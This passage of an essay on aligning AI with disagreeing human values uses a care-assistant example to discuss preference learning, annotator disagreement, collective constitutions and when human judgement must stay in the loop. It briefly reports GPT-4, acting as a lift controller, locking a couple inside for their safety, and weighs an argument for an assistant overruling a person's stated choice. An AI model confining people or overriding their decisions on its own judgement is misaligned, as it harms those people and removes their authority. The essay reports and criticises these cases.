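| Woman | 0.7 | 9 and 4 | 6 and 7 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Neighbour | 0.3 | 9 and 4 | 6 and 7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Son | 0.7 | 5 and 4 | 8 and 7 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

The neighbour and the son both choose the flat. A machine that assumed everyone shared the woman's scores would infer that both put less weight on independence than on safety. It would be wrong about the son, who cares about independence as much as his mother does. If someone then suggested a mobility scooter, which would let his mother go to the shops alone at some risk, the machine would predict that he would object, though he might favour the idea more than either his mother or the neighbour.

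To avoid this mistake, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues have each person compare two courses of action, once overall and once for each value. Their method learns a shared grounding from the comparisons by value. It then groups people who weight the values similarly and trains a separate policy for each group. They tested it on simulated societies, not real people.

The method lets weights differ between groups but assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. The researchers think this is realistic in many fields, such as medicine. They measure this agreement with a score called coherence, which is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which a person disagrees with the shared grounding. Because coherence is an average, it can be high even when a small group interprets a value very differently. If 5% of people meant the exact opposite of everyone else by "independence",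 coherence would still be 0.95.

Weights can also be hard to learn when the same choice serves several values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty in a simulation of drivers choosing routes. If the fastest route is also the cheapest, taking it doesn't show whether a driver cares more about time or money.

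### Three answers to a woman who has fallen

Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she fell again last night. Answer A lists the likely causes and what to do about them. Answer B comforts her. Answer C does both, but each a little less fully. Developers ask annotators which answers are more helpful, and 60% of the annotators look for information while 40% look for comfort.

| | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Mean utility | Borda count |
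|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: information | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: comfort | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: some of each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A beats both other answers 60% to 40%. It also has the highest Borda count, a voting score that here is the sum of an answer's vote shares against each rival. A scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while C scores 0.4 against A and 0.6 against B, for a total of 1.0. But C has by far the highest mean utility, because everyone likes it nearly as much as their favourite.

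Ordinary training would teach the chatbot to give A, the answer that 40% of people like least. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count when the comparisons depend on something the model can't see, which they call hidden context. Here, the hidden context is each annotator's idea of what would help. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. In the example, the Bradley–Terry formula would put A about 0.27 points above C, and C the same distance above B.

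More comparisons would not solve this. If C were worth only 0.1 to the 40%, they would still rank the answers B, C, A, and the data would be identical. But C's mean utility would fall to 0.58, and A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone.

People's indecision can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the annotators follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Those who want information only slightly prefer A to C, so they choose A 52% of the time. Those who want comfort choose C over A 71% of the time. C then wins 57% of the votes against A and comes first. This works only if hesitation means the same thing for everyone, but a confident person may choose quickly between two options she hardly cares about.

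Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students who want to go to college may never learn about aid that could help them afford it.

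### Is the average the right target?

The economist John Harsanyi argued for averaging. Tan and colleagues set out his theorem: if every person and the machine satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal ones by imagining someone who doesn't know which member of society she will turn out to be. In the example, she could choose A for a 60% chance of full value, or C for a certain 0.9.

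Tan and colleagues doubt that different people's utilities can be compared in this way, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't make them comparable. In this case the answer is fairly robust, because A would have the highest total only if a point were worth more than six times as much to someone in the 60% as to someone in the 40%. Similarly, someone would have to care very little about poorer students to side with the majority on the Pell Grant. In closer cases, the answer would depend on how much a point is worth to each group, and somebody would have to decide that.

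Developers could ask annotators to rate answers instead of comparing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings in the usual way does learn the mean. But the ratings would have to be honest and on a common scale, and one person's ratings of the same answer can vary widely.

Voting also gives people a reason to lie. If the 40% claimed to like C best and B second, C's Borda count would rise to 1.4, enough to beat A, which they like least. The 60% could respond by claiming to like C least, and A would win again. Paid annotators rarely know enough about one another to lie this way, but an organised group of users might.

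The comparisons don't show which kind of disagreement split the annotators. Developers could find out by asking them which answer is more informative, which is more comforting, and how much a reply to someone who has just fallen should inform and how much it should comfort. If the annotators agreed on all three questions, only the word "helpful" had divided them. If they agreed on the first two but not the third, they weigh information and comfort differently. If they couldn't agree on which answer is more comforting, because some people find a list of instructions reassuring, then "comforting" is ambiguous too.

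### How much people disagree

The best-known survey of disagreement about values in machines is the Moral Machine, a website where people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in some countries, such as Japan and Indonesia. Everyone could see who was young and who was old, so people disagreed mostly about how much weight to give age. The participants were volunteers who found the website, not a representative sample of their countries.

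Annotators disagree about more ordinary things. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% when two people choose between the same two answers. Choosing at random would give 50%. A typical question would produce the 65% rate if 77% of people preferred one answer and 23% the other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many such disagreements to answer length and format, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

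The figures are similar for judgements about harm and truth. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with any verdict that a comment was toxic, even after allowing for careless labelling. In another study, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half the web pages they examined. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by the material, such as an ambiguous sentence, from disagreement caused by the task or the annotators. These sources can interact, because people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence differently.

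Written principles can have the same problem. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played the controller of a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. The model learned that a deadly virus was spreading outside and that the government had ordered everyone to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

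He and colleagues then adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, and asked five language models whether chatbots' replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Each model could be close to the usual verdict and still produce this result, because five judges who each independently departed from it 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous about half the time. But for two rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations. One of these rules required a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the reply is, for example, a soup recipe. The judges were all models, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would disagree.

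Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement among its interpreters. One rule said that a reply must respect everyone's privacy and independence, among other things. In a study by He and colleagues, a model read this rule in 12 ways, based on methods that lawyers use to interpret statutes. The researchers scored disagreement from 0, if all the readings gave the same verdict, to 1, if they split evenly. Changing "must respect" to "must not infringe upon" cut the average score from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the seven people who checked the new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

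The change could substantially alter what a care assistant has to do. A duty to respect the woman's independence might require the assistant to help her stay at home, but the assistant could meet a duty not to infringe her independence by doing nothing. People may agree more about the new rule partly because it requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not be what the people who wrote the rule intended.

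### Predicting who disagrees, and when

A reward model could at least represent disagreement between people. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labelling which criterion each annotator had used. The method measures how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. In one version, this was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data lacked information that affected the scores.

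The ranges can also make a system more careful. Some users try to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, which are often very "helpful". On such prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so only 13.4% of the time, and was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions.

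But this comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. A veto is sensible when the answer explains how to make a bomb, but less so if a few people who can't bear any mention of death keep a doctor's frank advice from everyone else. The developers have to decide how cautious to be. The method also learns from comparisons alone, so it can't reliably measure how strongly each group feels about A, B and C.

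Gordon and colleagues also point out that if a model predicts 40% of people will call a comment toxic, a moderator still doesn't know who those people are or why they object. It may matter a great deal whether they are the people the comment insults. The researchers' system predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The moderator chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit that description, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and reports the median of those averages.

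Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset would have supplied. Their choices changed 14% of the verdicts. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse the verdict, so a moderator can see how much the verdict depends on her choice of jurors.

For the three answers, a developer might want a jury of older people who have fallen. If 75% of them looked for comfort, B would win every comparison. But if they rated the answers on the same scale, C would still come first, with 0.9 against 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. People who have fallen probably know more about what helps, which is a good reason to use such a jury. There is a similar case for a jury of doctors, though, and the ratings wouldn't show which jury to use. In Gordon and colleagues' system, the person building or running the classifier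 chooses the jury.

Pitis and colleagues try to remove some of the disagreement by specifying the context before asking which answer is better. A physics student and a five-year-old need different explanations of why the sky is blue, so an annotator who doesn't know who is asking has to guess which explanation is better. They show that a reward model's error is at most the sum of two errors, one in judging the context and one in judging what people prefer within it.

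They tested this with more than 20,000 examples, matched in pairs so that a change of context reverses which answer is better. A small reward model picked the right answer 51% of the time without the context and 86.7% with it. Further training on such examples raised its accuracy with context to 98.5%. Real conversations would probably be harder, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples so that the context would make the right answer clear.

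Context would help in choosing a reply about the fall. If the woman asks what to do next, A is probably best, but if she writes at three in the morning because she is frightened, B may be. She may also be frightened and have a head injury, and then someone must decide which fact should determine the reply. Context also does little to resolve the disagreement between the woman and her son, since they already know the same facts about her.

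### Asking people what they value

Another approach is to ask people about their values directly. "Collective Constitutional AI" describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The developers kept the statements that won enough support across groups with different opinions, and rewrote them as instructions for training.

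People can agree on a statement without agreeing on what it means. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, note that one shared statement said the AI should always do the right thing. The woman and her son could both vote for that. Other proposals openly contradicted each other, such as one asking for AI that accepts people of every race, religion and sexual orientation and another asking for AI trained without principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out some of the conflicts and missed others, so they also had a say in whose proposals counted.

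Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may value being able to talk intimately there, whereas whether it is open is a practical matter. A chatbot interviews each participant about a particular situation and writes their criteria on a "values card". Other participants then say which of two cards is wiser in that situation, and their answers form a network called a moral graph.

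The cards can show common ground that is hard to see in slogans. In a trial with 500 Americans, one question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants' criteria included encouraging her to make her own choice and helping her find people with more life experience to talk to. These two criteria come from opposite political camps, but a chatbot could follow both in one reply. With the woman's independence, one card might be about whether a plan lets her decide who comes in, and another about whether it lets her go out when she likes. Her son might then see that they had been arguing about two different things.

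In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had named them as experts. These results are promising for such divisive questions, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial doesn't show that people would like such a model's answers.

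Participants also said they finished with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already had, or formed them with the interviewer's help. The organisers chose the questions and the population, and a graph made by 500 Americans might look different from one made by 500 people in Indonesia.

### A standard for each job

Tan and colleagues suggest that the people an AI system affects should negotiate a standard for its particular role. The system would follow that standard instead of a single ranking of outcomes meant to fit everyone. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. People who rank outcomes differently may still agree on such a standard, much as drivers with different destinations agree to stop at red lights.

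A negotiated standard can treat some preferences differently from others. Tan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted short stories. A vote would allow the chatbot to do this, but a negotiated standard might give the copyright holders a veto, because they have a different kind of claim from readers who would enjoy the stories.

The woman, her son and the carers might agree that the care assistant will never arrange help with washing unless she has asked for it, will tell her son if she falls, and won't tell him who visits her. They could accept all three rules without agreeing on what independence means or how much it matters compared with safety. These rules are also easier to check than a utility function, since anyone can see whether the assistant told her son about a visitor.

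Tan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree could each use a separate assistant, provided this does little harm to others. That would work well if the woman and her son disagreed about how a chatbot should answer questions about history. It would not settle where she lives, because only one plan for her care can go ahead. Tan and colleagues also suggest following the standard that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. Predicting that standard saves time when an agreement has a small gap, but if the gap is large, whoever makes the prediction could fill it with their own views.

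A fair agreement also depends on who takes part and how much power they have. Tan and colleagues want standards that the developer can justify to everyone affected, and they say people may need new institutions to negotiate freely. If the son pays for the assistant and can cancel it, his mother may accept rules she would otherwise refuse. The neighbour who holds a key might also expect to be consulted. Before the negotiation starts, someone has to decide whether to include the neighbour and the two carers the mother sent away.

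## Does disagreement about value keep human judgement necessary?

The assistant itself could decide whether the neighbour and the two carers take part in the negotiation. Many people would feel that a machine shouldn't make that decision, and the dispute about independence suggests an argument for their view:

1. People interpret values differently, as the woman and her son do with independence.
2. Their behaviour doesn't show which interpretation the assistant should use.
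3. Choosing an interpretation is itself a value judgement.
4. So people have to make the choice.

The first three steps are fairly sound. With enough data, the assistant could learn what each of them means by the word, and perhaps that most people use it as the son does. But that wouldn't show that the most common meaning should apply in her house, because "use her meaning, because it is her home" and "use the usual meaning, because that is fair to everyone" are both moral claims. The assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between them. For example, a walking frame would serve both kinds of independence, but moving to the flat would not.

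The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. AI judges that compare care plans already produce thousands of value judgements. If disagreement disqualified the assistant, it would also disqualify the son, because his mother disagrees with him. The argument needs another premise to explain why a person should choose. Several premises are possible, and they support different kinds of human involvement.

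### What people know and the machine does not

Perhaps people have to judge because they know things that the machine doesn't. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) make this idea precise in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define judgement as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation (the payoffs), whereas prediction only estimates which situation one is in.

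Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose its software gives the payment a 95% chance of being legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment would cost £200, and refusing a genuine customer would cost £5 in lost goodwill. The expected cost is 0.05 × £200 = £10 for approving and 0.95 × £5 = £4.75 for refusing, so the bank should refuse. But if the lost goodwill would cost £20, the expected cost of refusing is £19 and the bank should approve, even though the prediction is the same.

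A simple version of their model shows how the two skills work together. Suppose staying at home is worth 6 to the woman, whether or not her balance recovers. Moving would be worth either 10 or 0 if it recovers, and either 10 or 0 if it doesn't. She hasn't thought about either case, so all these possibilities are equally likely.

| What she has to go on | Expected value of her best choice |
|---|---|
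| Neither prediction nor judgement | 6 |
| A perfect forecast of her balance | 6 |
| Judgement about both cases | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

With the forecast alone, moving is still worth 5 on average, so she stays. With judgement alone, she moves only if she finds the flat would suit her in both cases, which has a 25% chance. The forecast is worth nothing to her until she has worked out how she would feel about the flat, and one point after that.

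This explains why judgement is valuable, but not why a person has to supply it. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge because, they argue, AI couldn't work out a person's utility function except in simple experiments in closed environments. Since their model starts from this assumption, it can't be evidence for it.

Another of their papers, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), assumes that people can learn a payoff only by experiencing the situation. If so, a machine might learn payoffs from the record when cases recur. A bank that has refused thousands of genuine customers can count how many closed their accounts, and a machine could then predict the cost of a refusal. The bank still has to decide that lost customers are what matters. The woman has dealt with many carers, so the assistant could learn much about which ones she will accept. But she may move out of her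 home only once, so the assistant would have no earlier moves of hers to learn from.

The economists' other papers don't treat all human judgement as safe from automation. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) finds that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less valuable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) models tools that replace people's skill at carrying out a task, and whether these make judgement more valuable depends on the tool. But in Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published the same year, Agrawal still says that only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

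If human judgement is needed only because of what people know, their answers are evidence but don't settle the question. The assistant should ask people with the relevant experience until it can reliably predict their answers. After that, this premise gives it no reason to ask about cases of that kind.

### Who has the right to decide

People might instead have a right to make the choice, whether or not they would make it well. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play when developers train a model on their judgements:

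| Role | Who should annotate | If annotators disagree with the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension: they judge as the developers would | People who share or can copy the developers' views | The developers can overrule them |
| Evidence: they help to establish facts, including facts about what a community thinks | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample of the community | The developers have a reason to change their minds |
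| Authority: they decide how the system should behave | A random or representative group | The developers have a reason to comply, even if they aren't persuaded |

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often adopted without explicit defence. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if annotators are extending the researchers' judgement, but not if they are meant to represent the public. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classifies as the evidence role.

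The right role for human judgement depends on the question. For a question about a drug dose, Coyne recommends evidence from people who know the facts. To judge whether a phrase is offensive, developers need evidence of what the community thinks. They can decide a chatbot's tone themselves, but Coyne would give a representative group authority over whether it should take a stance on a political controversy.

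Authority doesn't depend on being the best predictor. If a model could forecast a referendum perfectly, a country would still have a reason to hold the vote, because people wouldn't have made the decision until they voted.

To give annotators real authority, developers would have to recruit a representative group, keep the members who disagree, and accept verdicts the developers dislike. They would also have to make clear to annotators that they are making a decision, for example by asking "Should the system be able to produce this?" instead of "Is this offensive?" Representation can make a practical difference. In a study described by Li (2026) in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'. Li also warns that participation can increase inequality, because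 some communities are better equipped than others to organise it.

A representative group could reasonably set rules for a care assistant that thousands of families use. The group has a much weaker claim to decide who washes this woman. She has authority over that because it is her body and her home, and her son's opinion doesn't take that authority away, even if he is right about the risks.

People can also delegate authority. The woman could let the assistant choose her groceries, and the public could choose principles for a model to apply, as in the experiment with a collectively written constitution. But Coyne points out that a model applying a principle interprets its words using what it learned from its training text. If the principle is "respect her independence", the model might therefore settle the dispute between mother and son by using the most common meaning, even though nobody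 chose that meaning.

### Gaps in the instructions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with incomplete contracts. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may seem complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee everything, covering everything they can foresee would cost too much, and some of what matters can't be verified or described clearly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

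They borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker paid only to carry boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job.

A rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes held equipment that trauma patients needed urgently, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients believed it was sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does, instead of relying on a fixed, built-in set.

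So gaps in the contract don't show that a person has to fill them. Someone needs authority to decide cases the contract doesn't cover, but under the economic theory that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have more effect on the value the two produce together. That could be the agent rather than the person who hired it. The theory works well for a firm that measures value in profit, but it is less help to the woman and her son, who disagree about what the assistant should produce.

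Incomplete instructions are a better reason to let people revise the standard. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party fill it. The woman and her son could agree on a trial month in the flat and postpone the decision about moving. For this to work, the assistant has to notice when it has reached a gap, stop, and ask a person the two of them have named in advance.

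People also need to keep settling some disputes themselves, because the norms a machine uses come partly from those decisions. If machines settled every dispute about independence, later machines would learn what independence requires mainly from earlier machines.

### Choices that need a commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason why people should decide some cases themselves. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) starts from gaps like the one the second handrail revealed, where neither option is better but the two aren't equal. Her example is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet by which tastes better right now. The choice is hard even though you have all the information you need.

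Chang calls options "on a par" when they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value. Options that differ in kind can still be compared, since a generous slice of pie is plainly better than a thimbleful of sorbet. When two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a new reason by committing herself to something about one of them. If the woman commits herself to a life among her neighbours, she may then have most reason to stay. She would create no new reason by drifting into staying, for example because nobody booked a van.

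On this view, even an accurate prediction can't replace the decision. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that she would commit to staying, and turns down the flat without asking her. She hasn't yet made the commitment that would make staying the better choice. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* suggests that machines can never create reasons this way. Even if they could, the commitment would be the assistant's, not hers.

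This argument depends on a disputed theory. Some philosophers think that one option in a hard choice is always better and that we don't know which. If they are right, a well-informed machine might know. Even someone who accepts that the options are on a par may doubt that an act of will can create a reason.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and seek human input, because tossing a coin is never a justified way to choose between options on a par. She doesn't want to ban machines from making choices for people, and notes that banks' algorithms have decided for years who gets a mortgage. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says she expects this approach to be expensive but necessary for alignment. She is now leading a research project on the idea, described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

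In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) explains why a typical optimising machine would miss such a choice. If it adds up weighted scores, it always finds a winner or a tie. It could instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but a terrible care plan could stay on that list just because it was £1 cheaper than the rest.

Wang proposes, but doesn't test, giving the machine several reward models with slightly different weights. The machine acts if they all rank the same option first, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. The woman scored her home 9 for independence and 4 for safety, and the flat 6 and 7. Her home has the higher total whenever independence gets more than half the weight. If the models' weights for independence ranged from 40% to 60%, their rankings would differ, so the assistant would ask her. The rankings would still differ if a second handrail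 raised the flat's safety score to 7.5. But if the weights ranged from 60% to 80%, every model would rank her home first and the assistant wouldn't ask. Someone therefore has to decide which weights are reasonable before the machine can identify hard choices.

Asking also takes time. Wang points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger, and that many hard choices don't matter much. Wang thinks you can pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, although Chang's rule against tossing a coin makes no exception for small choices. An assistant that asked the woman to commit to a brand of soup would annoy her. The commitment argument is most convincing for serious, personal decisions that can wait for an answer.

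### Someone to answer for the result

If the woman moves and is miserable, her son will want to know who is responsible. Coyne discusses the risk of a "responsibility gap", in which a system does harm and nobody has to answer for it. This risk is a reason for developers to keep responsibility themselves, which conflicts with giving authority to the public. If a representative group sets the rules, the developers have some grounds for saying that a harmful result wasn't their decision. Coyne also describes a dishonest version, in which a company keeps control of the decisions but claims that others made them. The company then seems less to blame, although it still has most of the responsibility.

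Someone can be answerable for a system without making every decision. A hospital, for example, can answer for its scanners even if no manager reads each scan. But the responsible person needs to know what the system has done, have time to examine its decisions, and be able to stop it. A reviewer who has to approve 400 care plans in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. She could take the blame for a bad plan but would have had little chance of preventing it.

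### The case for leaving it to the machine

A defender of machine judgement can reply that people are not very good at this work. They often contradict themselves when they judge the same thing twice. The woman's answer may depend on whether she slept well, but a machine could average her answers over many months.

It might even predict what she would decide on reflection better than she can tell it tonight. Suppose that her answer on a given evening matches her considered view 80% of the time, and that the assistant's prediction matches it 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the assistant will be right in 69% of the yes-or-no questions on which they differ:

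(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

This is a serious objection to the premise that people know more. But nobody could establish the 90% figure without comparing predictions with conclusions that she, or people like her, actually reached after reflection. Longer-range predictions, such as those in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, are much harder to check. An assistant that acts on its predictions may also change the views it is predicting. And even if it is probably right, it can tell her why it expects her to change her mind, then ask her again tomorrow, instead of overruling her.

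Human checking can also become a formality. Agrawal and colleagues' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* shows theoretically that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. If reviewers let mistakes in care plans pass as often as participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment accepted swapped answers, 91 of every 100 would get through. The participants weren't looking for mistakes and had little at stake, so trained reviewers should do better. But a reviewer who reads the machine's explanation first may find it persuasive even when it is wrong.

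Operators could have reviewers record their own decisions before seeing the machine's. They could also plant faulty plans among the real ones. If a reviewer caught only 5 of 20 faulty ones, the operator would know that her approval was weak evidence that a plan was sound.

The defender's last point is that people still disagree after a human decides. If the son chooses the flat, his mother still disagrees with him, and another family in the same circumstances might have chosen differently. A machine could at least treat similar families alike. This is a good reply to the claim that disagreement alone justifies human control. But a fair human procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Coyne notes that people often see majority rule this way, particularly when those who lose one vote may win others. A machine's verdict doesn't give the son that reason unless he and his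 mother had agreed to let it decide.

### Four jobs

"Human judgement" covers at least four jobs. Someone has to decide what independence will mean in the woman's care, apply that meaning to particular cases, check the results, and revise the standard when it no longer works. The premises give these jobs different amounts of support:

| Premise | Setting the interpretation | Deciding cases | Checking results | Revising the standard |
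|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know more | Partly: they know what they mean | In unfamiliar cases | Yes: they live with the results | Yes, when their lives change |
| People have authority over rules that bind them | Yes | Where they have kept the decision for themselves | Yes, though they can delegate it | Yes |
| Instructions have gaps | No: a machine could fill them | Only where shared norms give no answer | Yes, to find the gaps | Yes |
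| Hard choices need commitment | For a person's own life | In serious personal choices | No | If she commits herself to something else |
| Someone must be answerable | Yes | No, if someone answers for the system | Yes | Yes |

The case for human control is weakest for routine decisions. Once the woman has said that nobody may help her wash unless she asks, the assistant can apply that rule to each new carer without consulting her. It should consult her about moving, because that decision is unfamiliar and hard, and it concerns her own home.

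People have good reasons to check plans, but they may do it badly. A machine could pick out the riskiest plans so that a person has enough time to examine those properly. The person would still need a standard to check them against, and the woman and her son might disagree about whether a plan had failed.

People can't completely separate setting the rules from deciding cases. If they learn payoffs only through experience, as *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* assumes, someone who stops deciding cases will gradually know less about what the rules should be. Suppose the assistant chooses every carer for five years, and the family then has to decide whether to change its rules about who may come in. The woman will have met the carers, but she won't have had to choose between a kind one who is always late and a punctual one who talks over her. It may be worth letting her choose some carers herself,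 even if the assistant would have chosen just as well.
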